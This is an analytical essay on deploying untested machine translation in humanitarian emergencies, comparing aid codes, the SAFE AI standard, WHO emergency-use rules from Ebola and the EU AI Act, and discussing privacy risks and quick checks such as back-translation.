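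Their most uncomfortable example concerns the companies behind the models. They cite reports that during the US strikes on Iran in spring 2026, a military system using Anthropic's Claude helped about twenty analysts produce up to 5,000 target recommendations a day. The IRC lists Anthropic among its supporters. An Iranian refugee who knew of the military use might hesitate to type in her address, even though that use is not evidence of whether Signpost's answers are accurate.

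Kapila describes two cases from a Rohingya refugee camp in Bangladesh. Officials had wrongly removed a woman named Razia from a food register. A chatbot passed her complaint to a person with the power to decide, and she was back on the register within a day. In the other case, an automated system cut off aid to Azmat, an elderly man who couldn't update his biometric records, and he could not reach anyone about it. Two cases can't show how often either outcome occurs, but they show why the critics and the IRC both insist on a way to reach a person.

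Much therefore depends on what the IRC does with the time it saves. The critics have little to object to if a moderator spends that time with the woman whose husband has her passport. But if the moderator is lost in the next budget cut, their warning about second-class help will have come true. Neither Annan nor Cisco reports how long people wait for a caseworker after the software hands them over, which would be the most useful figure.

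## What humanitarian "do no harm" codes ask of an untested tool

Many aid organisations have signed codes that include their own version of "do no harm". These codes matter because courts seldom deal with aid workers' use of translation apps after a disaster, and a family that acts on a wrong translation can rarely sue.

### Mary Anderson and the medical maxim

The medical maxim concerns a doctor and a patient, who gets both the benefit and the side effects of a medicine and can usually refuse it. The aid workers' version comes largely from Mary Anderson, an American economist who worked with aid organisations in the 1990s to study how relief affects wars. Her book *Do No Harm* (1999) describes how aid can worsen a conflict even when it also feeds the hungry. Fighters steal food and sell it, and one group resents another that receives more, so the harm often falls on people who never got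 the food.

Anderson thought aid could do harm, but she considered it a fallacy to infer that withholding it would do none. Her rule is therefore also a reason not to hold back a useful tool.

### What organisations have promised

The Red Cross movement and a group of large charities drew up a code of conduct for disaster relief in 1994 (IFRC, *Code of Conduct for the Movement and NGOs in Disaster Relief*). The Sphere Handbook, which Sphere (2025) describes as one of the most widely known sets of humanitarian minimum standards, adds four protection principles. The *Core Humanitarian Standard on Quality and Accountability*, revised in 2024, lists nine commitments to people in crisis. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which brings together UN agencies and other large aid organisations, has issued guidance on handling data.

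Two newer texts deal with AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works in armed conflicts, adopted a policy in 2024, and *Trying to square the circle* (Devidal, 2024) explains the thinking behind it. CDAC Network, an alliance that works on communication in crises, published a standard called SAFE AI in 2026 with two partners.

| Text | What it requires | Who must follow it |
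|---|---|---|
| Code of Conduct, 1994 | Put the duty to help first; answer to the people helped as well as to donors | Organisations that sign, by their own will |
| Sphere protection principles | "Avoid exposing them to harm" | Organisations that adopt them |
| Core Humanitarian Standard, 2024 | Support that "does not cause harm to people or the environment" | Organisations that adopt it, and some donors' partners |
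| Inter-agency data guidance | Use data for a defined purpose, and no more than it needs | No one by law |
| ICRC AI policy, 2024 | No AI where "effective safeguards are not available" | ICRC staff |
| SAFE AI, 2026 | No AI where urgency is the main reason for it | No one by law |

None of these texts is a law. The *Code of Conduct for the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement* is voluntary, "enforced by the will of the organisation accepting it". But a donor can make a voluntary standard a condition of funding, which makes it nearly compulsory for a small charity that depends on its grants. Denmark's emergency relief fund, for example, requires organisations to adopt the Core Humanitarian Standard, according to *External Endorsement & Recognition of CHS and CHS Verification* (2026).

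The *Core Humanitarian Standard on Quality and Accountability* (2024) promises support that causes no harm. Taken literally, that would rule out human translators too, since professionals also made potentially significant errors in hospital instructions in Haitian Creole. A workable reading is that an organisation must look for likely harms, reduce them and put right the ones that happen. Under that reading, an organisation may use an untested tool but must check what happens.

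### The AI standard and the first 72 hours

*SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of AI into three tiers of risk. Translating a report for a colleague usually falls in the lowest tier, which requires one or two days of assessment. The middle tier requires one to two weeks. The paper's example of a use where a mistake can kill is spoken translation during medical triage, where staff decide who gets treated first. The highest tier has no fixed timetable, and an organisation must design the tool with the people who will depend on it.

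Nobody can do that while people are trapped under rubble. McElhinney and colleagues acknowledge this in a box headed "There's an emergency!", where they recommend the framework mainly for operations that are already running and for planning ahead. Their trial of joint design in Kenya's Kakuma refugee camp relied on years of earlier work there by another organisation, FilmAid Kenya.

Their contract terms have the same limit. They want suppliers to give notice of changes to a model and, for high-risk tools, to let the organisation postpone an update. That might have helped an office that used Microsoft's system for notices in Somali, since the system's scores fell significantly between 2025 and 2026. But a nurse who downloads a free app has no contract to negotiate. McElhinney and colleagues think private accounts with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini are the most common way staff use AI, and they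 advise organisations to bring this use into the open rather than ban it, which would only hide it.

The hardest rule for an untested tool to meet is on their list of reasons to refuse AI. An organisation should pause, redesign or stop if its main reason is "urgency, cost pressure, or donor expectation" and not clear evidence that people will be better off. A strict reading would have ruled out the Myanmar translator, because no one had evidence that it worked in rescues. A more sensible reading is that urgency is a reason to help people quickly, but not evidence that a particular tool will help them. Having four Burmese speakers proofread 50 phrases took less than an hour and provided a little evidence.

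CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* page lists a version 1.2 from August 2026, which keeps the three tiers. Independent auditors are planned but not yet in place, so each organisation judges its own compliance.

### The argument for using the tool now

People who want to use an untested tool at once usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. People are dying now.
2. Some communication is better than none.
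3. The people using the tool can catch its errors.
4. Nobody ends up worse off than they would be without it.

If all four were true, there would be little reason to wait.

People are dying in the first days after an earthquake and in most cholera outbreaks, but this is a reason for speed only if the tool arrives in time and carries messages on which lives depend. Microsoft's Creole translation engine appeared twelve days after the Haitian earthquake, and a notice about repair grants is not a life-saving message. Devidal warns against confusing "the urgency to think about AI with an urgency to use AI".

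**Some communication is better than none.** Whether this is true depends on what people would do if nobody told them anything. Take the nurse's warning about the well, and suppose that the app either translates it correctly or reverses it. Let *s* be the share of households that drink from the well if they hear nothing, *c* the share after a correct warning and *w* the share after a reversed one. The app does more good than silence if its accuracy is above

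(w − s) / (w − c)

Here are two invented towns:

| | Hear nothing | Correct warning | Reversed warning | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People trust the well | 60% drink | 10% | 90% | 37.5% |
| People already suspect it | 20% drink | 10% | 90% | 87.5% |

In the first town, even a bad translator saves lives, because most families were going to drink the water anyway. In the second, a translator that is right five times out of six does more harm than good, because families trust a nurse over their own suspicions. Real families might distrust a warning that contradicted what they could smell, which would lower the accuracy the translator needs. The calculation also treats a garbled sentence as equal to silence, although a garbled sentence may waste time or cause panic. The same app can still be worth using for one message and not for another, and the nurse can often guess which kind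 she has by asking what people will do if she says nothing.

People using the tool can often catch its errors in conversation, but mostly can't in a printed notice. McElhinney and colleagues want a human expert to evaluate AI output wherever a mistake would have more than minor consequences. For a translation, that expert has to know both languages, and people usually argue for using the app because no such person is available.

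Errors can also become hard to spot once survey answers are transcribed, translated or summarised. An analyst who sees only the English can't tell when an answer has lost its most important clause. KoboToolbox, software that aid organisations use for surveys, now offers automatic transcription and translation of spoken answers. Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* accepts that these features can save work and improve some aspects of the data, but warns that they also influence what an organisation keeps and notices.

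An untested tool will leave some people worse off. Some family will get an instruction with its meaning reversed. Another may lose its interpreter if a clinic stops paying her once it has an app. The patients she interpreted for might then get worse help, while patients whose language she didn't speak get better help.

The losses can also fall on one community, which was Anderson's worry. A camp might have Arabic and Dinka speakers and a hotline that relies on commercial translation. In the 2026 tests, there were usable systems for translating to and from Arabic but none for Dinka in either direction. Staff would hear far more from the Arabic speakers and would tend to send trucks where they understood the requests. Organisations promise impartiality, meaning help according to need alone, and one that relied on this hotline would unintentionally break that promise.

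A weaker version of the premise may be enough. If each family has a better chance with the tool than without it, and nobody can know beforehand which family it will harm, then each has a reason to accept the risk. Doctors accept vaccines on the same grounds. This reasoning works for 200 households that speak the same language, but not for the camp, where anyone can tell in advance that the tool will serve the Dinka speakers badly. The organisation owes them something else, such as an interpreter.

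### The argument for waiting, and what it costs

The case for waiting starts with the people affected, who did not choose the tool, depend on the organisation that did, and usually cannot check what the tool tells them. Devidal describes a precautionary approach in which the ICRC uses AI only when it makes a tangible positive difference. In *An inside look at ICRC's AI exploration* (Root, 2023), the ICRC's Philippe Stoll explains that the organisation tries out ideas in a "sandbox" in Luxembourg because it does not want to create new problems for people by using something it has not tested in a safe place.

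Many people feel that it is morally worse to give a family a wrong instruction than to fail to give a right one. This intuition has some force here because the family trusted the nurse, but it is weaker for an aid organisation than for a passer-by. The organisation came to help, and its own code puts the duty to help first, so it also fails in its duty if it stays silent while a family drinks bad water.

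The harm from waiting can be estimated. Suppose the nurse reaches 200 new households a day in the town where people trust the well, and the app is right nine times in ten. Each day she keeps about 84 households from drinking the water, after subtracting those the app misleads. With a perfect translation she would keep 100 from drinking it. If she spends one day having the translation checked and corrected, she reaches 84 fewer households that day and 16 more each day afterward, so she makes up the loss on the sixth day after the check. If the test took a week, making up the loss would take more than a month.

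In the town where people already suspect the well, the same app stops only four households a day from drinking the water, while a perfect translation would stop 20. Spending a day on checking means four more households drink, but the benefit of the check makes up for that the next day. Waiting therefore does little harm when the tool adds little to what people already know, and great harm when they know nothing. In both towns, having a bilingual neighbour take a minute to read the two sentences is better than either waiting a day or not checking at all.

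The harm caused by waiting is easy to overlook because its victims are less visible. A family that followed a bad leaflet can bring it back, but if a family catches cholera because nobody warned them, their illness looks like any other case. This gives a cautious organisation a reason to wait too long, while donor pressure and shrinking budgets push it to deploy sooner. HPN (2024), a network that publishes research for aid workers, noticed attitudes to AI shift from risk-averse to risk-neutral in three years.

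Waiting also helps only if someone uses the time to test the tool. Bansal and colleagues cite a review of 355 papers from the five years to 2025 on language technology for social media in crises. Almost none of those papers dealt with translation.

### Learning from people in a crisis

Using a new tool in a disaster is partly an experiment, even if no one calls it that. In an essay for Edinburgh Law School, Matthew Hunt, an ethicist at McGill University, recalls that a report on the 2010 Haitian earthquake called it a "living laboratory" for new technology. He grants that new tools can help people but worries that trying them in a crisis can widen power differences and undermine dignity.

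Hunt, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) apply this concern to translation in *Ethics at the Intersection of Crisis Translation and Humanitarian Innovation*. In *Values, ethical attentiveness and emergent humanitarian technologies*, Hunt argues that an organisation should keep paying attention to neutrality, justice and accountability, as well as harm, throughout its use of a tool, rather than settling the ethics once when it approves the tool. He calls this ethical attentiveness.

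This is more useful to a field team than a single yes or no. A team that starts using an untested app on Monday can still have a bilingual person read that day's messages on Tuesday, and stop using the app if they are bad. But the team can't take back messages it has already sent, so the approach suits conversations better than posters.

O'Mathúna and Hunt (2020), in *Ethics and crisis translation*, draw on the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur to argue that translation is more than a mechanical exercise, and that taking an interest in someone's language is a way of respecting them. A frightened woman may want an interpreter to sit with her, which even a phone that translates perfectly cannot do. But if there is no interpreter, respect for her is not a reason to withhold the phone as well.

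### Languages in war

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026) argues that governments should train more military linguists instead of buying AI software to meet language needs in war. As of 2016, fewer than 500 people in the British armed forces had professional proficiency in a foreign language.

Several of its arguments apply to aid. Speech recognition does worse with unfamiliar accents, and its accuracy on Mandarin tones dropped from about 95% for single tones to 80% in continuous speech. People also convey much of their meaning through gestures and polite formulas. A Persian shopkeeper who insists that the goods are worthless, for example, is being courteous and still expects to be paid. The Phraselator, a device US forces used in Iraq, got in the way of human connection in trials in Nepal. The head of the Israeli Intelligence Corps'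 language school said in 2025 that the Gaza war had shown "how wrong it was to believe that technology can replace human beings".

Other arguments in the essay are out of date. It uses Swahili as an example of a language with too little training data, but Google's Swahili translation was usable in both directions in the 2026 tests. Its evidence that machine translation was sometimes "fatally flawed" comes from the Bosnian War of the 1990s, decades before today's systems. It also argues that correcting machine translations takes too long, with up to three corrections per sentence, but in the hospital tests, correcting a machine draft took less than half as long as translating from scratch.

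The most useful part of the essay for aid workers is its discussion of interpreters' weaknesses, which it raises to explain why armies need their own linguists. In Vietnam, local interpreters altered translations to avoid upsetting their American employers. In Iraq, American officers were warned that an interpreter might have an agenda, and interpreters themselves risked persecution or death. In a civil war, a local interpreter may belong to one side or have a cousin who does, and a woman who has been raped may refuse to speak through a neighbour. For such a conversation, a patient may reasonably prefer an app because it has no local ties, if she knows how often it is wrong.

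Unlike an army, which can spend years training linguists, an aid organisation that deploys at short notice has to work with the people and phones it finds. It can still train staff beforehand in the languages of places where it expects to work.

### A message from Sagaing

Even a perfect translation can harm someone if the wrong people read it. Most translation apps send the text to a company's servers, often in another country. The company may keep the text, train on it or lose it to hackers, or its government may order it to hand the text over. Data that an aid organisation collects can also serve commercial or intelligence purposes, a danger McElhinney and colleagues call dual-use risk.

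The 2025 earthquake struck Myanmar in the middle of a civil war, and the area around Sagaing was contested. Here is an invented text message in Burmese from a woman there:

> My brother Min Thu, 24, is under the monastery wall near the market. His leg is crushed. He left the army last year.

| Part of the message | Does a rescuer need it? | Does the translation program need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Min Thu, 24 | The name, to call out to him | No |
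| Under the monastery wall near the market | Yes | Yes, unless she marks it on a map |
| His leg is crushed | Yes | Yes |
| He left the army last year | No | No |

Myanmar's army imprisons deserters. If the rescuer pastes the whole message into a Chinese company's chatbot, the company will hold a deserter's name, injury and location, and China's government is on good terms with the generals. An American company would be subject to a different government, with its own interests. The chance that this one message reaches the army is small, and Min Thu will probably die if nobody digs him out, so the rescuer should translate it.

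Ten thousand such messages in one company's records pose a greater risk, because a single leak would expose everyone. The rescuer can't cut out the dangerous sentence because he can't read Burmese. His organisation can reduce the problem by asking for the name, place and injury in separate boxes and sending only the injury to the translation program. A nurse writing an outbound message can leave names out herself.

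Ticona and Anastasopoulos point out that a model downloaded to a laptop sends nothing abroad, though their small models translated worse than commercial services do. That privacy may justify a worse translation of a list of patients in a contested town, but not of "boil your water," which contains nothing confidential.

Leaving out names does not always make data safe. A message such as "Twelve wounded men in the school" identifies nobody but could still lead to an air strike. The inter-agency guidance covers non-personal data for this reason.

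A person trapped under rubble can hardly give meaningful consent, but consent matters for how their data is used afterwards. McElhinney and colleagues treat training an AI system on data that people gave to get help as a new use, which the organisation must explain to them separately. By that standard, Microsoft should not have received the Haitian text messages as training data unless the senders had been asked. Because UN agencies and the ICRC are largely immune from national courts, these voluntary rules may be a survivor's main protection when dealing with them.

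### Saying that a machine is speaking

McElhinney and colleagues hold that people have a right to know when a machine is involved in decisions about them, and that organisations should tell them before a tool goes live, through channels those people already use. Devidal suggests that an organisation should probably not use an AI system if it can't explain when, why and how it does so.

In the field this could be a fixed message that a person has translated and recorded beforehand: "A machine is translating. It makes mistakes. If something sounds strange, stop me." Playing it takes a few seconds and gives the listener permission to object, which a polite or frightened person may need. The app should not translate the message, because it could mistranslate the warning. The listener must also have another option. Devidal wants an accessible alternative for people who can't or don't want to rely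 on AI, which on the first night may only be gestures or a neighbour.

The Core Humanitarian Standard promises that people can "safely report concerns and complaints and get them addressed", and McElhinney and colleagues want a staffed complaints channel from the first day. This is harder when an Amharic speaker who got a wrong instruction has to complain in Amharic to an office that used the app because nobody there knew Amharic. Machine translation can help, because it is much better into English than out of it, and people who cannot write can record a voice message. An interpreter employed by the organisation may soften complaints about it, as the interpreters in Vietnam did. Machine translation avoids that conflict of interest, although it may garble the details.

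Someone then has to read the complaint and be able to withdraw the tool. Refugees consulted at Kakuma said that organisations had ignored the views they gave. McElhinney and colleagues write that an organisation with no recorded incidents over a long period should check whether its reporting works. This applies to the Myanmar translator, which has no published complaints.

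## How medicine and EU law handle emergency use of unproven tools

Humanitarian codes leave each organisation to judge whether an emergency justifies an untested tool. Doctors faced the same question about untested drugs in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, and the World Health Organization (WHO) listed conditions for using them. The European Union has since written emergency rules for AI systems into law.

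### Ebola and the WHO's conditions

When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, no drug or vaccine against it was licensed. A few experimental ones existed, mostly in tiny quantities, with little evidence of how they worked in people. The WHO asked a panel of experts whether doctors could use them anyway. The panel's report, *Ethical considerations for use of unregistered interventions for Ebola viral disease*, also covers how to gather data during treatment and who should get the scarce supplies.

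The framework that followed is called MEURI, for monitored emergency use of unregistered and investigational interventions. Under WHO's *Guidance for Managing Ethical Issues in Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2016), doctors may offer an unproven treatment outside a clinical trial if the outbreak has a high death rate and they meet these conditions:

1. No proven treatment exists.
2. Researchers cannot start a clinical study immediately.
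3. Early data, at least from laboratory or animal studies, suggest that the treatment is safe and works, and a qualified scientific committee expects more benefit than harm.
4. The national authorities and an ethics committee approve.
5. Staff have the resources to keep the risks low.
6. The patient gives informed consent.
7. Doctors monitor the treatment, record the results and share them promptly.

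The last condition separates MEURI from a doctor trying a drug on a hunch, because it lets other doctors learn from what happened to each patient.

Formal use was rare at first. The WHO's research ethics committee reviewed 24 new Ebola protocols between August 2014 and April 2016, and only two were for monitored emergency use. The subcommittee that handled them worked quickly, reviewing documents as they came in, but had no lay member.

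Doctors used MEURI again in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, until a randomised trial of four treatments could start that November. Two of the treatments saved clearly more lives than ZMapp, the best-known experimental drug of 2014. Records from emergency use could hardly have shown this, because they include no comparable group of patients who received a different treatment.

This is the main weakness of MEURI, and it explains why the Pan American Health Organization's COVID-19 guidance, *Emergency use of unproven interventions outside of research* (2020), treats proper research as the moral priority. The guidance allows emergency use only where trials are not feasible, for example because hospitals are overwhelmed.

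Schaefer (2024) criticises the MEURI framework as an attempted middle ground between the ethics of treatment and the ethics of research. A doctor is supposed to do what is best for the patient, while a researcher also collects data for the sake of others, and under MEURI one person does both. At a seminar reported by Epidemic Ethics (2022), the bioethicist Ignacio Mastroleo defended emergency use in principle but argued that authorities must also forbid unproven treatments likely to cause harm. The seminar report also describes the framework as complex and not well known, which is a serious drawback for rules that people must apply in a hurry.

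### What counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Their providers must manage risks, ensure accuracy, and complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For emergency systems, the provider normally carries out this check itself.

The high-risk list includes systems that evaluate or classify emergency calls, decide where to send first responders, or sort patients for emergency care. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples:

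| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Rating emergency calls by urgency | Yes |
| Ranking patients in an emergency department | Yes |
| A chatbot that judges how urgent a mental health crisis is | Yes |
| Transcribing a panicked caller's words and picking out keywords | No |
| Showing rescuers where casualties are, without ranking them | No |
| Translating transcripts of asylum interviews | No |
| Answering asylum applicants' common questions | No |

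Having a person make the final decision does not change a system's class. That seems right for a program that labels messages "Critical" or "Low", because staff may never open the low-ranked ones. The draft covers calls and text messages to emergency services run by a public authority or a state-recognised private organisation. In Europe, a line like Haiti's Mission 4636 would count if the state recognised it. A charity's information hotline might not, although people would surely text it about gas leaks too.

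Translation on its own is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, a passage from the Act's preamble, gives "translation of initial documents" as an example of preparatory work with very little influence on the later decision. That description fits sorting paperwork but not emergency medicine. In Willie Ramirez's case, a doctor made every decision himself and still went wrong partly because of one misunderstood word. Even the error-ridden Somali hospital instructions would not count as high-risk just because they were translations.

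A translation program can lose this exemption when an office combines it with other software. The European Commission treats connected programs as one system if together they influence a decision about a person. If an office uses one program to translate Amharic messages into English and another to rank them, both would therefore be part of a high-risk system.

General chatbots are harder to classify. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses. An organisation that turns an ordinary chatbot into a message sorter, even just by writing a prompt, may also take on the provider's legal duties. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of the year, but only the EU's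 Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Article 46

Article 46 lets a national authority allow a high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting people's life and health. The authority must first receive a justified request, and the permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues.

The Article 46 exception is narrower than MEURI, under which the WHO accepts that nobody yet knows whether the drug works. Article 46 lets a provider deploy a system before finishing the conformity assessment, but the authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, including the one on accuracy. An authority could hardly reach that conclusion about a sorting tool that nobody had tried in the relevant language.

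If there is an imminent threat to life, the Act lets police and civil protection authorities start using the system and ask for permission during or after its use. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard all of the system's outputs. An aid organisation is not normally a civil protection authority, so it would have to ask first.

Suppose a fire service used a call sorter for two days and then lost permission to use it. Taken literally, the order to discard outputs would make the service delete the urgency ratings, which are the best evidence of how often the sorter was wrong. The WHO's framework would require the service to keep and publish them.

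### Dates after the July 2026 change

The EU postponed the high-risk duties with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | First date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed uses, such as call sorting and triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
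| Article 46 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The emergency exception came into force 16 months before the duties it is an exception to. Until December 2027, a system that sorts emergency calls needs no permission under Article 46, because the Act does not yet require the assessment.

Systems already in use by then are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear how these rules will apply to a tool built on a language model that its supplier updates every few months.

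One modest duty already applies. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), organisations that use AI must take measures to help their staff understand it. An aid organisation could sensibly do this with a short briefing on which languages an app handles badly.

### Aid organisations working outside the EU

The Act covers organisations established in the EU that use AI systems, and those elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. *AI Act User Friendly Version*, an edition of the text by the law firm VdA, confirms that the Act can apply to systems deployed abroad in certain circumstances.

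A French charity sorting distress messages in Chad appears to fall under the Act as a user of the system, even though all the messages come from Chad. If it built the system itself, its duties as a provider are less certain, because the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU. An American or Chadian charity doing the same work would normally be outside the Act, unless somebody used the results in Europe.

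Article 46 would not help even the French charity, because an authority can only allow a system within its own country. The Act protects affected persons only if they are located in the EU, so the family that sent the message has no such protection.

The Act matters very little for the nurse with the message about the well. Her app only translates, so it would probably not count as high-risk even in a flooded European town. The WHO's conditions don't bind her either, since they concern medical treatments, but they are more useful for judging what she is doing.

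### The WHO's conditions on the first day of a flood

The table applies the conditions to her two sentences about the well and the sachet.

| WHO condition | What it would mean for the nurse |
|---|---|
| No proven alternative | She has looked for a bilingual neighbour, a telephone interpreter and a checked phrase, and found none |
| No time for a trial | Nobody who reads the language can look at the two sentences before she needs them |
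| Early evidence of benefit | The app has decent scores for translating into this language |
| Approval | Her organisation has agreed to this kind of use |
| Resources to limit risk | She can reach the same households again with a correction |
| Consent | The family knows a machine is translating and can refuse |
| Results recorded and shared | She keeps the English, the translation, the date and the name of the app |

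Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the nurse than for an Ebola doctor. A drug trial takes months to organise, but a schoolteacher can check two sentences in a minute. The nurse could therefore meet this condition at nine in the morning and no longer meet it at ten, when the schoolteacher arrives.

Test scores play the role of animal studies and have a similar flaw. Results on encyclopedia sentences may not carry over to a warning about a well, just as results in monkeys may not carry over to patients. Test scores are still useful for ruling tools out. Google's Swahili translation would meet the condition, but its Ethiopian Tigrinya translation would not. Testers have already found its translation into Tigrinya inadequate, so Mastroleo's argument for forbidding some treatments applies more closely than the argument for allowing unproven ones.

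An organisation could decide before a disaster which languages and uses it accepts, and leave the nurse to check whether her case is among them. Nobody has an ethics committee for translation apps on standby, and convening one on the first night would be impractical. The WHO's committee managed rolling reviews during an epidemic, so reviewing a list of languages between disasters should be possible.

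The two earthquake translators would have met some of the conditions. Microsoft later published scores for its Creole engine, and the Myanmar team's check of its 50 phrases counts as early evidence. But neither team published much about what happened when people used the tools, whereas MEURI requires doctors to report their patients' outcomes.

### Where the comparison with drugs holds

Translations are easier to monitor than drugs. An Ebola patient may recover because of the drug, good nursing or luck, so ten recoveries prove little without a comparison group. A speaker of the language can check a saved translation a week later, for example to see whether it left out a "not", without a comparison group. Finding out whether fewer families fell ill would still take a proper study.

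An end date also makes sense for emergency use of language models. Permission under Article 46 is temporary, and MEURI is supposed to give way to a trial as soon as one is possible. An organisation could, for example, allow unreviewed translations for the first three days and extend that only after a speaker of the language had read a sample. Without an end date, a tool adopted because there was no alternative tends to stay in use after one becomes available.

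### Where it fails

At the doorstep, a nurse can ask for consent by playing a recorded explanation, and the family can refuse. Consent is impractical for a poster, because asking thousands of readers would take far longer than having the poster checked. Labelling the poster as machine-translated and getting local leaders' agreement would be worthwhile, but neither is consent, because readers still have no chance to refuse. The poster therefore needs more checking than the doorstep conversation to be equally acceptable.

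A doctor treats patients one after another and can stop if the first few get worse, but a poster may reach the whole town before anyone knows how the first reader understood it. The nurse can partly get the same chance to stop early by putting the poster up at one water point and talking to people there before printing the rest. With 20 equally busy water points, a bad translation would then mislead about 5% of the readers.

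A translation app can change after it has been approved. A company that altered an experimental drug halfway through would normally need new approval, but a translation provider needs no permission to release an update that causes version drift. It is therefore risky to approve an app for a whole emergency, as an authority might approve a drug. It is much safer to approve the two sentences about the well, because no update can change them once a speaker has read them and the nurse has printed them.

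## What can be checked in the first hours and days

A speaker of the language can check two printed sentences in a minute. Checking an app that a team will use for whatever comes up during the day is harder, because the team doesn't yet know what sentences it will type.

Published guidance helps only a little. McElhinney and colleagues issued checklists with the SAFE AI standard, in which they tell organisations to test a system in the languages people actually speak and to look for dropped negations. They say the checklists include no minimum set of tests and no pass marks. CLEAR Global's *Language technology for humanitarian action* (2024) lists principles, such as giving speakers a say in how others use their language data and identifying where the technology isn't appropriate or wanted.

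The timetable below combines steps from different sources. The timings are estimates of what a small team could manage, and no aid organisation has tested the whole sequence in a disaster.

| When | What to do | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Before any disaster | Map languages, translate fixed phrases, sign up speakers | Lewis and colleagues' Crisis Cookbook; McElhinney and colleagues |
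| Hour one | Confirm language, dialect and script; rank uses and rule some out | Bansal and colleagues; CLEAR Global; McElhinney and colleagues |
| Hour six | Two speakers judge about 20 chosen sentences | Taira and colleagues; Khoong and colleagues |
| Day one | Check a random sample of real translations, log errors, take complaints | WHO; McElhinney and colleagues |
| Day three | Extend, restrict or stop each use | WHO; McElhinney and colleagues |

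### Before any disaster

A language map can be one page per district. It should list the languages people speak at home, the ones they can read, and the script they read them in. An office can get this wrong even with months to prepare, as happened with the ballot form that was meant to be in Yugtun but was written in Siberian Yupik.

Translating phrases in advance is cheap. CLEAR Global's *The future we need includes every language*, an appeal for donations, puts the cost of translating 2,500 words of disaster plans at $250, or ten cents a word. At that price, the nurse's 15-word message about the well and the sachet would cost $1.50 per language, and translating 100 ten-word phrases into ten languages would cost $1,000. The real cost would be higher, since a fundraising figure may leave out a second reader and the recordings.

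Agreements with speakers matter just as much. Some of the speakers should live far from the likely disaster area, because those nearby may be looking for their own families. McElhinney and colleagues want organisations to pay community members for their time and to budget for it from the start. CLEAR Global offers tip sheets on interpreting conversations about sensitive topics, which a bilingual teacher with no interpreter training could read beforehand. Its *guides and training materials* also include two guides to designing digital tools with people in a crisis, but these suit the months between disasters better than the first night.

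### Hour one: which language, and which uses

The quickest test of language and script is to send one line of the app's output to a local person's phone and ask them to read it aloud. If they can't, the app may have written Sorani instead of Kurmanji, or, in Myanmar, the phone may be using the wrong one of the two Burmese encodings. In another minute, the team can ask people which language they speak at home and which they would rather read. It can then look up published translation scores for that language in the direction it needs.

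Next the team decides what the app may do before anyone has tested it. McElhinney and colleagues advise choosing the higher risk tier when in doubt. One possible ranking looks like this:

| Use | If the translation is wrong | In hour one |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a patient where it hurts | The answer rarely fits, and the medic asks again | Use the app |
| Reading incoming messages | A truck goes to the wrong village | Use the app, and phone back before sending anyone |
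| Ranking messages by urgency | Nobody opens a message ranked too low | Have people skim every message instead |
| Posters and text alerts | A whole town follows the same mistake | Wait until a speaker has read the text |
| Doses | A child gets too much or too little | Fixed phrases only |
| Consent to an operation that can wait | A patient agrees to something else | Wait for an interpreter |

Staff also need a short briefing. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) found that people who can't read the other language rely too much on translations, mostly because they don't know what else to do. Seeing the effects of errors during the study made them reconsider. Five minutes on the Fulfulde example in which "fever" became "frog", followed by a list of what to do instead of relying on the app, would probably help more than a warning that the app makes mistakes.

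### Checks that need no speaker

In the first hours the team may have no speaker to ask, so it is left with checks that use software.

Back-translation is the most popular check. A nurse who has translated "Do not drink from the well" pastes the app's output back in and asks for English. If she gets "Drink from the well", at least one of the two translations is wrong, and she should not use the output. If she gets the original sentence back, the first translation could still be wrong.

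Translating a message back into English can miss an error when the original English is ambiguous. Suppose a doctor types "Hold the kidney medicine", meaning to pause it, and the app picks a verb that means to grip something in the hand. The patient reads nonsense, but the obvious English for that verb is "hold", so the doctor gets his own sentence back. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) cites early research in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" came back perfect. Translation software also tends to produce likely wording. Warnings about wells usually contain "do not", so translating one back may restore a "not" that the first translation lost.

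Oksanen measured how often errors disappear in back-translation. He took farm-machinery manuals in 24 languages and planted 5,332 errors in the translations, one per passage. He changed numbers and units, swapped words for their opposites, weakened "must" to "should", and removed negations and conditions. A small language model translated the passages back into English, and a program checked whether each error was still visible. It was visible in 81% of passages overall and in 85% of those with a removed negation.

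Oksanen then trained the same model on other manuals from the manufacturer, as a company might do to improve its translations. The share of visible errors fell to 65%, and for weakened obligations it fell from 94% to 30%. A standard quality score rose from 80 to 85 at the same time, because the model had learned to reproduce the English that normally appears in such manuals. An aid organisation that trains a translation model on its own emergency phrases should therefore use a different model for back-translation.

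The 81% figure is not a good estimate for a nurse in Chad. The model was tiny, and it was tested on mostly European languages, which are easier. But the program was given the error to look for, while a tired person comparing two similar English sentences doesn't know which error to look for.

Translating back with a second app is free but may not add much. When Anyaegbuna and colleagues compared 1,550 back-translations by a different model with those by the same model, the average scores for closeness in meaning differed by less than 0.001. They conclude that using one model in both directions did not inflate their results. The averages are reassuring, but *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports that automatic scores are often too high when only the key word is wrong, because almost everything else in the sentence is right.

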